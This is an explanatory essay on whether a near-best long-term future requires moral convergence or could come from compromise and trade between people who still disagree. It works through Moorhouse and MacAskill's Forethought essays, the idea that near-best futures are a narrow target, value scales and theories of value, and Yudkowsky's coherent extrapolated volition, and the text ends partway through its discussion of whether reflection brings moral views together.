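# Whether a near-best future requires moral convergence or can arise from compromise

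## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Some philosophers think that only a small share of the futures open to humanity would achieve most of the value within its reach. If they are right, one of these rare futures might come about because most people come to hold the correct moral values and act on them, or because people who still disagree trade and compromise. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill set out these two possibilities in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third part of a six-part series from the research organisation Forethought. They doubt that most people would converge, but they are cautiously hopeful about trade.

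One of their examples shows why agreement might be unnecessary. Most people in it hold fairly ordinary moral views and want happy human communities near Earth. A minority are total utilitarians, who judge a population by the sum of the wellbeing in it and so want the distant galaxies filled with the best possible lives. Without either group persuading the other, the majority can shape the Milky Way as it wants while the minority settles everything beyond. The majority gives up almost nothing it cares about. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that humanity could still affect 20 billion galaxies, so the minority gives up only about one part in 20 billion of what it wanted.

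The bargain would fail if the majority instead believed, as some environmentalists might, that the rest of the cosmos should stay a nature preserve forever. The two sides would then want opposite things for every galaxy. If each side's losses grew in proportion to the number of galaxies, a split that gave one side 90% of what it wanted would give the other only 10%. One side would have to change its mind before both could call the future near-best. Whether compromise is enough therefore depends on what the parties want, what "near-best" means, and whose moral view is used to judge the future.

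### How to measure the value of a future

Moorhouse and MacAskill use three thresholds. A *best feasible future* is as good as humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, which they set at the 99.99th percentile of likely outcomes, so about one outcome in ten thousand would be better. A *near-best future*, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50% of that value.

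The percentile is based on the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign, not on anyone's actual forecast. MacAskill (2025) explains in the collected *Better Futures* series that this observer knows far more than anyone does today but still cannot predict chaotic events. Each moral view ranks outcomes differently, so each has its own best feasible future. A future with a flourishing Milky Way and nothing beyond it may be near-best for the majority in the original example, but for the total utilitarians it has only about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

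Measuring 90% of a future's value requires a scale, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define using gambles. They assign 0 to extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and has no morally valuable successor, and 1 to a guaranteed best feasible future. Any other future has value *p* if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and 1 − *p* of extinction. For example, a future is worth half as much as the best one if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best one and extinction.

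The same method covers futures worse than extinction. If certain extinction were exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and some terrible one, the terrible one would have a value of −1.

A wonderful future can score badly on this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all very happy, at peace and free to live as they like, with nature restored on Earth and minimal suffering among animals. Anyone who gives this future less than half the value of the best feasible one must judge it worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction. Eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that it is far from obvious that great futures are rare when measured this way. MacAskill adds that someone who judges a gamble better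 need not choose it, since it may be very wrong to take such a risk on behalf of other people.

A rise from 10% to 20% adds exactly as much value as a rise from 45% to 55%, because crossing a threshold adds no value of its own.

The scale works only for moral views that obey four axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their theory of choice under risk:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
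- Transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles every comparison.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two prospects, at the same odds, does not change which is better.

Several serious views break these rules. Someone might hold that a future of deep religious tradition is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a future of scientific discovery, which violates completeness. A view on which even the slightest chance of extreme suffering outweighs all possible happiness violates continuity. Other people deny that outcomes can be good or bad from an impartial standpoint. But the scale can still apply to a view that forbids certain acts whatever their results, provided that the view ranks outcomes.

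MacAskill calls completeness a very substantive assumption, though he notes that the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that some incomplete views still permit this kind of measurement. He also thinks most people today probably have no ranking of futures that such a scale could represent. That is a large concession, since the discussion concerns bargains between whole populations. The percentages fit the tidied-up views that philosophers write down, or that people might reach after long reflection, better than they fit what most people now believe. MacAskill also leaves aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process.

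### What makes a view correct, and what it is to aim at the good

Moral realism, in MacAskill's definition, is the view that there are objective facts about value, true independently of what anyone happens to think. Antirealism denies that such facts exist. One form of antirealism, subjectivism, ties what is better to somebody's preferences, either the ones a person has now or the ones that person would have after ideal reflection. (Academic philosophers often class subjectivism as a weak kind of realism, which can confuse a reader who moves between the two literatures.)

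The question about convergence and compromise makes sense whether or not moral realism is true. For a realist, the correct view is the true one, and if the two groups in the galaxy example contradict each other, at most one of them holds it. An antirealist can take "the correct view" to mean the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. Two antirealists may then judge the same future by different standards, and an antirealist who hopes for convergence hopes that other people will come to share the preferences that their own reflection would produce. For readers who find the idea of realism confused, Forethought suggests predicting instead whether humans, aliens and AI systems, starting from very different places, would arrive at the same moral views under the right conditions, and whether the reader would endorse those views.

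Someone can believe the correct view without acting on it. To discuss what motivates people, philosophers use two Latin terms that distinguish ways of wanting something. For example, Bob says he wants to speak to the manager. If the manager is a friend, and Bob would have no interest in anyone else who held the post, he wants the manager *de re*, "of the thing itself". If he has a complaint for whoever is in charge, he wants the manager *de dicto*, "of what is said", and he may first have to find out who that is.

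Moral motives divide in the same way. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would continue even after learning that something else was better, she is doing good de re. If she would switch because she wants to do what is best, whatever that is, she is promoting the good de dicto. Only the de dicto motive gives her a reason to look for moral mistakes in her plans.

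This motive has a poor reputation in academic philosophy, where critics call it fetishistic; MacAskill cites Bernard Williams for the classic discussion. They object that a good person helps a friend for the friend's sake, not out of devotion to an abstraction called "the best". MacAskill replies that if great futures are rare, humanity would reach one only by coincidence unless enough people were trying to. The motive may therefore be useful, but critics can still find it unattractive.

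### Three routes to a near-best future

In *widespread convergence*, most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and are motivated to act on it de dicto. Forethought calls this WAM-convergence, for widespread, accurate and motivational. Because only people with power need to converge, even a global dictator could bring about a mostly-great future if reflection led dictators to the truth and made them care about it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed something like this. Widespread convergence also assumes reasonably good conditions, above all that no early decision has closed off the best futures.

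Under *partial convergence with compromise*, only a minority comes to hold the correct view and devotes most of its resources to it, bargaining with everybody else. Forethought sets the lower limit for this minority at roughly one person in a million, again weighted by power, or about 8,000 people today. The total utilitarians with their distant galaxies would be such a minority if their view were correct.

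The remaining possibility is that people reach a near-best future *without anyone aiming at it*. This might happen if what people want for themselves is close enough to what is best overall, just as sailors who care only about their wages can still bring a ship to the right island. Forethought thinks this is unlikely if great futures are rare.

People with the correct moral view could also impose it by force. MacAskill sets that case aside because he sees no reason why they would be more likely to win a fight.

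### How the question arose

An early version, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), proposes that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". For example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond and guesses that it is there. The diamond is in box B, so Fred wants box B in the sense that matters for this proposal.

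The AI was to act on these extrapolated wishes only where they converge. A strong and clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%, so Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote. He also required more agreement the narrower the future the AI would steer towards, and less for preventing something. If near-best futures are rare, they are the kind of target for which his scheme requires the most agreement. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values do not converge among the main problems with the proposal, and reports that Yudkowsky considered his text obsolete almost as soon as it was published.

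The AI researcher Christiano (2013) distinguished two stories of how the future could be good in *Why might the future be good?* In one, people who want the best for themselves bargain with each other and end up with a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people have altruistic values broadly like Christiano's own and use their influence to make the world better. Neither story requires everyone to agree. But Christiano was asking about a good future, which is a lower bar than a near-best one. A world with a twentieth of the possible value could still be good, and far better than the present one. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later reply, questions whether humanity can count on even a good future. It argues that people with the right values could gain outsized influence and still fail to make things go well, and that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise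 probability to success.

Toby Ord's article "Moral Trade" (*Ethics*, 2015) examines exchanges that people make for moral reasons, and Forethought draws on it in discussing how compromise could lead to a near-best future. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an undated and unsigned draft of early thoughts, shows why the question matters in practice. If civilisations that avoid the obvious disasters have a 50% chance of arriving at roughly the correct values, the best policy is to prevent extinction, collapse and lock-in, and to leave the rest to later generations. If the chance is one in a billion, trying to influence which values prevail looks much more worthwhile.

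In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after analysing them in more depth. These figures are judgments rather than calculations. They are also averages, so an expected value of 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and a future of almost no value otherwise, or the certainty of a future one tenth as good.

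Small differences in these numbers greatly change how much more there is to gain from improving the future than from protecting it. MacAskill gives an example close to his own views, in which humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and a future worth 10% of its potential if it does. Removing every risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of a best feasible future. Making every surviving future a best feasible one would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. With a 95% chance of survival and a future worth 5%, the ratio is 361, and with 99% and 1% it is 9,801. MacAskill does not conclude from this that improving the future should take priority over protecting it. He is less sure that anyone knows how to improve it, and he considers this the strongest argument against prioritizing that work.

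## Whether near-best futures are a narrow target

Those ratios are based on the assumption that a typical surviving future would be worth only a small fraction of the best feasible one. If most futures that avoided catastrophe were near-best, people wouldn't need to agree about morality or bargain over it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that near-best futures are a narrow target, because few of the futures humanity is likely to reach would achieve most of the value available.

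Their argument assumes that humanity survives but that people try no harder than they do today to work out what is best and bring it about. A moral view is *fussy* if very few of the resulting futures are mostly great by its standards (they suggest fewer than 1%, weighted by probability) and *easygoing* if many are. Because this assumption excludes the deliberate effort that convergence or compromise would supply, someone can think the target is narrow and still expect humanity to hit it. Similarly, very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers looked for the ones that can.

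### How one mistake could spoil a good future

Since the rise of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and even the victims often did not see that these were wrong. The present also looks badly flawed from most moral viewpoints, though people disagree about why. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year. Cosmopolitans, who care equally about people wherever they live, point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress the misery of tens of billions of farmed animals a year, which they think may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

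An optimist can answer that people will correct these wrongs once they are rich and well informed. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the common-sense utopia, with its happy people, freedom and restored natural world, to test this answer. They use the term "easygoing liberalism" for the view that such a future would be at least mostly great, because people could live as they wished. They therefore look for mistakes that could persist even in a world of contented people.

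A society could be mistaken about how many people there should be. Total utilitarians value a population by its total wellbeing. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse. Suppose one future has 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, and another has a trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. To total utilitarians, the smaller population is worth 1 trillion and the larger one 5 trillion. With a critical level of 10, the smaller population is worth 900 billion and the larger one minus 5 trillion, which is worse than extinction. A society could choose the wrong policy without anyone noticing, since its inhabitants might be glad to be alive either way.

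Digital beings could one day far outnumber humans. If people owned them as they own software today, these beings might be much worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffered. Owning them might also be wrong in itself, and shutting one down might count as a death. But if they had full voting rights, they would soon hold most of the votes, because their population would grow faster than the human one. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important might then see the future as almost worthless.

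The main theories of wellbeing have similar practical implications today. Money, health and education tend to make people feel better, which is what matters to a hedonist. They also help people get what they want and make room for friendship and knowledge, which objective-list theorists count as good in themselves. But a civilisation that could design minds could fill a galaxy with machines that felt bliss and had no friendships, knowledge or autonomy. A hedonist might consider this the best possible use of a galaxy, while an objective-list theorist might consider it an almost complete waste.

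Mistakes in dividing up space may be especially hard to undo, because the first settlers could take control of nearly everything that will ever be within reach. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a few people might own almost all of it. If everyone receives an equal share and cannot easily trade it, much of it may go to people who have no use for it. Settlers might also use up their resources too fast because they wrongly care less about later years. Someone in 2100 who discounts value by 2% a year would accept losing half a unit every year for a million years, starting in 2300, to gain one extra unit in 2101.

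These examples give anyone unsure about morality good reason not to assume that a contented society is a mostly-great one. They do less to refute easygoing liberalism, because someone who holds that view can deny that a small population, or a galaxy of blissful machines, would be a serious mistake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest why the best futures may seem closer than they are. People often think their lives would be almost perfect if they had one particular thing, but raise their standards once they get it. They may judge whole societies the same way. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the inhabitants of a flawed future might not notice what was still missing and so have no complaints.

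### A model with five factors

If the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1, one mistake can spoil everything by making a single factor very low. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

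In their toy model, a future's value is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so each extra factor halves the value of the average future, which is 2⁻ᴺ for N factors. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which counts as the best feasible future in this model, is worth about 0.48.

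The essay does not report how many of these futures would be mostly great, but the answer follows from its assumptions. With five factors, the share of futures worth more than *x* is

1 − *x*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24), where *L* = ln(1/*x*).

A mostly-great future must be worth at least 0.239, half the 99.9th-percentile value, and the formula implies that 1.6% of futures meet this threshold. The essay's general definition of a best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile instead. By that standard, the best feasible future is worth 0.64, and 0.6% of futures are worth at least half that. The choice of percentile therefore determines whether the share is above or below the suggested 1% limit for a fussy view.

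The result also depends heavily on the factors being independent. They would probably be correlated, because a wise and well-governed society would tend to get many things right at once. In the extreme case, all five factors always have the same score *u*, and the future is worth *u*⁵. The best feasible future is then worth almost 1, and a future is mostly great if *u* is above about 0.87, which happens 13% of the time. (This is again a calculation from the model, not a figure in the essay.) Mostly-great futures would still be a minority, but they would be eight times as common as when the factors are independent.

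The range of the scores matters even more. If every factor fell between 0.9 and 1, the worst possible future would be worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and every future would be mostly great. So the model alone cannot establish that the future is fragile. That also requires reasons to believe that a rich and contented society could score close to zero on something important, and those reasons have to come from examples like the blissful machines.

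A product of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be negative, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering animals across galaxies. If one of the five factors ran from −1 to 1, half of all futures would be worse than extinction and the average value would fall to zero. The share of mostly-great futures would drop from 1.6% to 1.1%. Moorhouse has said that he and MacAskill left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely. Including them narrows the target, and also makes helping humanity become more powerful without first improving its values look riskier.

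The researcher Carl Shulman argues that if the value of the future depends on a great many factors, improving one achieves little because people will still get most of the others wrong. With 100 factors, perfecting one raises the average value from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹, which is still almost nothing. Shulman thinks much more is at stake if people would get things right unless something stopped them, such as a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims.

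MacAskill replied to him in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay. He accepted the point for 100 factors but not necessarily for five. An improvement could matter a great deal if society had already got every other factor right, or if it raised all the factors together. But if one improvement can raise all the factors, they share causes and are not independent, so 13% may be a better guide than 1.6%.

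### Views on which value grows with resources

Another argument for a narrow target starts from how achievable value grows with the resources (matter, energy, space and time) that people control. On a *linear view*, such as total utilitarianism, doubling the resources doubles the achievable value, because each region adds to the total independently of the others, at least on a large enough scale.

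Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value grows faster than resources. Someone with such a view would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner. They also set aside views on which value grows without limit but more slowly than resources. They think these views share most of the problems of both linear and bounded views.

On a linear view, a mostly great future requires people to use most of the available resources and use them well. A civilisation that used 80% of the resources, at 60% of the efficiency of the best feasible future, would achieve 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of that future's value and just miss being mostly great. A common-sense utopia around the Sun would achieve only about one part in 10²², even if it used the Sun perfectly, because there are about 10²² stars within humanity's possible reach.

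Using resources well would be especially difficult if value per unit of resources were *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few uses are many times better than almost all the others. Wealth, unlike height, is fat-tailed, with some people many thousands of times as rich as the average adult. City sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes are also fat-tailed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think experiences may follow it too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the bliss of his epileptic episodes in similar terms. They suspect both men of exaggerating. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

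A twofold difference in value between remembered experiences is weak evidence that possible uses of a galaxy differ in value by a factor of thousands. Moorhouse and MacAskill rely more on the enormous range of things an advanced civilisation could build, including minds very unlike human ones. If regions add value independently, one arrangement of matter probably produces the most value per unit, and the best future would repeat it almost everywhere. Writers on the subject call this arrangement *hedonium* if only pleasure counts. If a typical happy society produced a thousandth as much value per unit as the best arrangement, filling every galaxy with such societies would achieve only a thousandth of the possible value.

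They add that anyone merely unsure whether value is fat-tailed should expect a fat-tailed distribution. This is true in that a mixture of the two possibilities has a fat tail. But someone who gives a 50% chance to value being more evenly spread should still give a 50% chance to ordinary uses of resources doing fairly well, so being unsure does not make the target any more likely to be narrow.

Even for a total utilitarian, extra resources might matter less and less. If the best hope were to find a way to create infinite value, people would try the most promising methods first, and each later attempt would add less to the chance of success. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the future would still have to be devoted to something very specific and unusual.

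### Views that put a limit on value

Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia around the Sun. The gamble is worth at least 0.00001 × 0.9, or 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the utopia is worth at most 10⁻²², so the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times better. Many people find this hard to accept, which is one reason to prefer a *bounded view*, on which value cannot exceed some upper limit.

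Putting a limit on the value of the whole universe makes little practical difference. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Suppose its value is *x*/(*x* + 1,000,000), which never reaches 1, and that life elsewhere already makes *x* equal to 1 million. If humanity could add at most 10 to *x*, adding 5 would achieve 50.0001% of the difference it could make. The curve is nearly straight over this short distance, so the view is linear in practice and makes near-best futures just as narrow a target as a linear view does.

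An easygoing bounded view must instead limit the value of the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. The limit must be low enough for something like a common-sense utopia to get close to it. Even then, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, much depends on how the view combines good things with bad ones.

Let *g* be the amount of good in a future and *b* the amount of bad, and let *v* be a function with an upper limit that turns amounts into value. *Separate counting* applies *v* to *g* and −*b* separately and adds the results, giving *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*). *Joint counting* subtracts the bad from the good and then applies *v*, giving *v*(*g* − *b*).

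For example, let *v*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1) for positive amounts, with negative amounts counting equally in the other direction. One unit of good is a single star system with a common-sense utopia, which is worth 0.5 and so just counts as mostly great. One unit of bad is a star system that is equally bad. The two methods then give these values:

| Future | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
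| 5 good systems, no bad ones | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 good systems, 1 bad one | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10²² systems, 1 of them bad | just under 0.50 | almost 1 |
| 10²² systems, 9 of them bad | 0.10 | almost 1 |
| 10²² systems, a quarter of them bad | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| Equal numbers of good and bad systems, about 10²² in all, plus 9 good ones | almost 0 | 0.90 |

If goods and bads are counted separately, one bad star system among 10²² is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. That is the same fraction as four millionths of a cent out of the world's wealth of about $400 trillion. Once the good is close to its limit, no amount of extra good can make up for the bad. Many people think the worst futures are worse than the best ones are good, or that there is no limit to how bad things can get. If they are right, even less bad would be enough, and someone might create that much on purpose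 as a threat. Separate counting therefore makes near-best futures a narrow target, although it makes a large amount of good easy to achieve.

Joint counting is easygoing, since a future can be near-best even if a quarter of it is bad. But as the table's last row shows, if good and bad balanced exactly across the affectable universe, the future would be worth no more than extinction. Nine more good star systems would make it near-best. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale-tipping", and they do not think such a small change should make that much difference.

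Limiting the value of humanity's own contribution can favor a plan with worse prospects for the universe, even when nothing bad happens. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 4 units of good, whatever humanity does. Plan A adds 6 units in either case, for a total of 6 or 10. Plan B adds 11 units in the first case and 3 in the second, for a total of 11 or 7. Plan B looks plainly better, since it gives an even chance of 7 or 11 rather than 6 or 10. But the function above gives A a value of 0.857 and B an average of 0.833, so a person who followed this view would choose A. Philosophers call this a violation of *stochastic dominance*.

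Very bad futures also pose a problem. If their badness has no limit, or only a very distant one, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst would then cancel out a near-certain chance of the best, and extinction might be the safer choice. If badness does have a nearby limit, adding an enormous amount of suffering to a future already close to that limit would make it barely worse.

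Some readers of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* were more sympathetic to joint counting. One objected that separate counting depends on what counts as a single good or bad thing, which might be a moment, a life or a galaxy. If it is a moment, every headache in a happy life adds to the bad, whereas if it is a whole life, the headaches only reduce that life's total. Separate counting may therefore be extremely fussy or quite relaxed, depending on a choice that nobody has justified.

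The same reader suggested multiplying people's average wellbeing by a factor that grows ever more slowly as the population increases. One more happy galaxy would then barely change the value of a future that already had many. MacAskill agreed that this would avoid scale-tipping and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a simple version of the view. But he replied that the view would still be linear in practice unless it applied only to humanity's contribution, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good. The reader accepted these as serious weaknesses.

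Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are possible but occupy a small and unattractive part of the range. An easygoing liberal can reasonably reply that every precise view in this area has consequences that are hard to believe. Linear views lead to accepting the 0.001% gamble, and proofs in population ethics show that no theory can satisfy every condition that seems obvious. The objections to joint counting therefore need to be weighed against the objections to its rivals, and how a person weighs them will depend partly on how strongly they feel that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than the gamble.

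### When nobody knows which view is correct

Someone unsure which view is right might try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with equal confidence in three views. The first sets no limit on how good or bad the future can be, the second limits only how good it can be, and the third limits both. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is about 0.53, so it narrowly counts as mostly great even though the first view is extremely fussy.

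But this average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, and the size of that gap depends on how large the affectable universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone averaging in this way would then have had to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its earlier weight in decisions of a fixed size, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

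They find two other methods more plausible. One rescales the views so that the value of possible outcomes varies equally widely on each. The other matches the views where they seem to agree. The unlimited view and the view with only an upper limit treat bad things in the same way, while the two limited views treat good things in the same way. Matching the views at these points makes the stakes much higher on the unlimited view.

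The method used to combine moral views can change which option comes out ahead. In one example, a cautious option gives a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. A risky option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia counts as 1 and dystopia as the worst feasible future, a simple average across the views gives the cautious option about 0.53 and the risky one about −333, because the view with only an upper limit puts the worst future at −10,000. Equalising the spread of the views puts the cautious option only slightly ahead, and matching the views where they agree makes the risky option far better.

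Moorhouse and MacAskill do not choose between these two methods, but they tentatively conclude that fussy views should usually have more influence on choices between futures better than extinction. For someone unsure which view is correct, the target may therefore be narrow in practice, even if an easygoing view has a good chance of being correct.

### Whether to aim at a narrow target

Moorhouse has acknowledged a "missing mood" in measuring everything against the best feasible future. The joy, freedom and discoveries in a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best would still be real, and could far exceed everything humanity has achieved so far. Such a future might sound barren because the best one would be so much better.

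How narrow the target is affects what people should try to do. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that aiming for a perfect society can lead people away from improvements within their reach. He called this problem "The Choice". One option is what he described as "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" (quoted in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, 2017), and the other is to pursue an ideal.

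The problem arises because institutions affect one another, as Gaus (2018) explains in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*. A change that would be good in an ideal society may do harm in the present one. People may have to make their society worse before they can reach a better one, and they may never get there or may find that the better society was not possible. An article from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, gives the example of revolutionary communists who opposed gradual reforms because they feared that workers would lose interest in revolution if society improved somewhat.

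The five-factor model has no low hills of this sort. Raising any factor increases the value of the future and never lowers another factor, so every improvement is also a step towards the best future. Gaus's problem arises only when improving one thing damages another. That seems likely in real societies, which is a further reason not to take practical advice from the model.

A reader with a similar worry asked Moorhouse why anyone should aim for a narrow target they will probably miss instead of a very good future that is easier to reach. Moorhouse agreed that trying to maximise the chance of a great future could be a mistake, because it might lead people to give one ruler enormous power in the hope that the ruler would decide well. He proposed only that people consider, as a rule of thumb, whether an action makes great futures more likely. He also distinguished the plan with the highest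 expected value from the plan that is right to choose. He hopes that aiming for great futures and improving ordinary ones will usually call for similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

Some of Gaus's critics reply that people can often work for nearby improvements and an ideal at the same time. Doing both is easier when they agree on the ideal. In Gaus's account, people in a uniform society can imagine few alternatives to it, while those in a diverse society can imagine more but disagree about which to look for.

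## Whether reflection would bring moral views together

People who disagree about the ideal today might come to agree if they thought about it for long enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, report that many people they talk to expect this, including people who doubt that objective moral facts exist. Whether anyone would act on the resulting beliefs is a separate problem, but widespread convergence first requires shared beliefs. It isn't obvious why people would reach the same beliefs if there are no moral facts to discover.

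### Reasons to expect agreement

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Many of their disagreements are about facts. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements arise because one side has reasoned badly from shared principles, and would admit the mistake if someone pointed it out. If most moral disagreement has these causes, better information and clearer thinking should remove most of it.

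The historical record is somewhat encouraging. Over the last few hundred years, prevailing views have improved on slavery, civil rights, democracy and the treatment of women. The World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981, shows that as countries industrialise and then move into knowledge work, people tend to become more secular and care more about self-expression and less about survival. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

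A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary suggested two reasons why this might continue. People who are richer and happier, and who were not abused as children, have more time and emotional capacity to think about ethics. And although most people follow the morality of polite society, a few actively look for the truth, and their weak but steady influence could gradually change everyone else's views.

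Some philosophers have defended convergence under ideal conditions. In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argued that claims about what people have reason to do are true only if fully rational people would all want the same things. *Should we expect moral convergence?* quotes his view that we can "have some confidence" that they would. Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, considered the arguments carefully and were free from distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of three rival theories (Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism) agree about which acts are wrong. But people who agree about which acts are wrong could still disagree about what to build in a distant galaxy.

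Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes also depends on those wishes agreeing to some extent. He imagined people growing wiser together, because some of the ways they influence each other make them kinder. In one of his examples, Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A wiser Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI would not count the murder among his wishes.

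Yudkowsky also expected three kinds of trouble. *Spread* means nobody can predict what a person would want after reflection. *Muddle* means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the final wish to the person today. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, he thought the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but should not fill their lives with them.

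Yudkowsky later explained that "coherent" in the proposal's name does not mean that people's extrapolated wishes must agree. Where reflection could lead to different conclusions, he wanted the AI to keep options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* notes, for example, that nearly everyone might prefer not to be turned into paperclips. Such agreement could prevent a disaster, but it would do almost nothing to settle which of the remaining futures is best.

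The most ambitious hope is that AI systems will resolve ethical questions that human philosophers have not. Forethought quotes Nick Bostrom's comparison of great philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. Superintelligent systems might reason about ethics better than any human and find arguments nobody has thought of. Each person might also be able to run billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years from a different starting point. If people disagree mainly because ethics is too hard for them, these advances would do much to resolve their disagreements.

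### Why present agreement may not last

People who agree about health and wealth today may disagree much more once technology lets them pursue their ultimate aims directly. For example, a hedonist's ideal life might leave a person with hardly any preferences to satisfy, and someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what you want might consider that life worse than an ordinary one.

Forethought imagines two such people each listing improvements in order of priority. Both lists begin with ending easily cured diseases and then extreme poverty, and they may match for a long way down. Eventually the lists diverge, and after that each step towards one person's ideal rules out the other's. So even a long record of working together is poor evidence of whether the two would still agree at the end of their lists.

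People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could diverge much further as they do more. Two people who set off from the same spot must still be near each other after walking 10 metres, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles. Even if their directions differ by only one degree, they will be about 1.7 miles apart by then. Future people could diverge even more if some redesign their own minds and become very different kinds of beings while others stay human.

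Moorhouse and MacAskill also model reflection as a random walk, in which each person's view drifts with no preferred direction. On average, the distance between two people then grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for 100 times as long leaves them 10 times as far apart. The average distance between two people is √2, or about 1.4, times the average distance of either one from the starting point. A commenter objected that the choice of two dimensions was arbitrary. Moorhouse agreed and added that people would drift apart faster with more dimensions.

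The random-walk model assumes that nothing draws people towards the same view. If something pulled them back towards a common point, and pulled harder the further they strayed, the average distance between them would eventually stop growing. The model therefore illustrates what happens without such a pull, but it isn't evidence that no pull exists.

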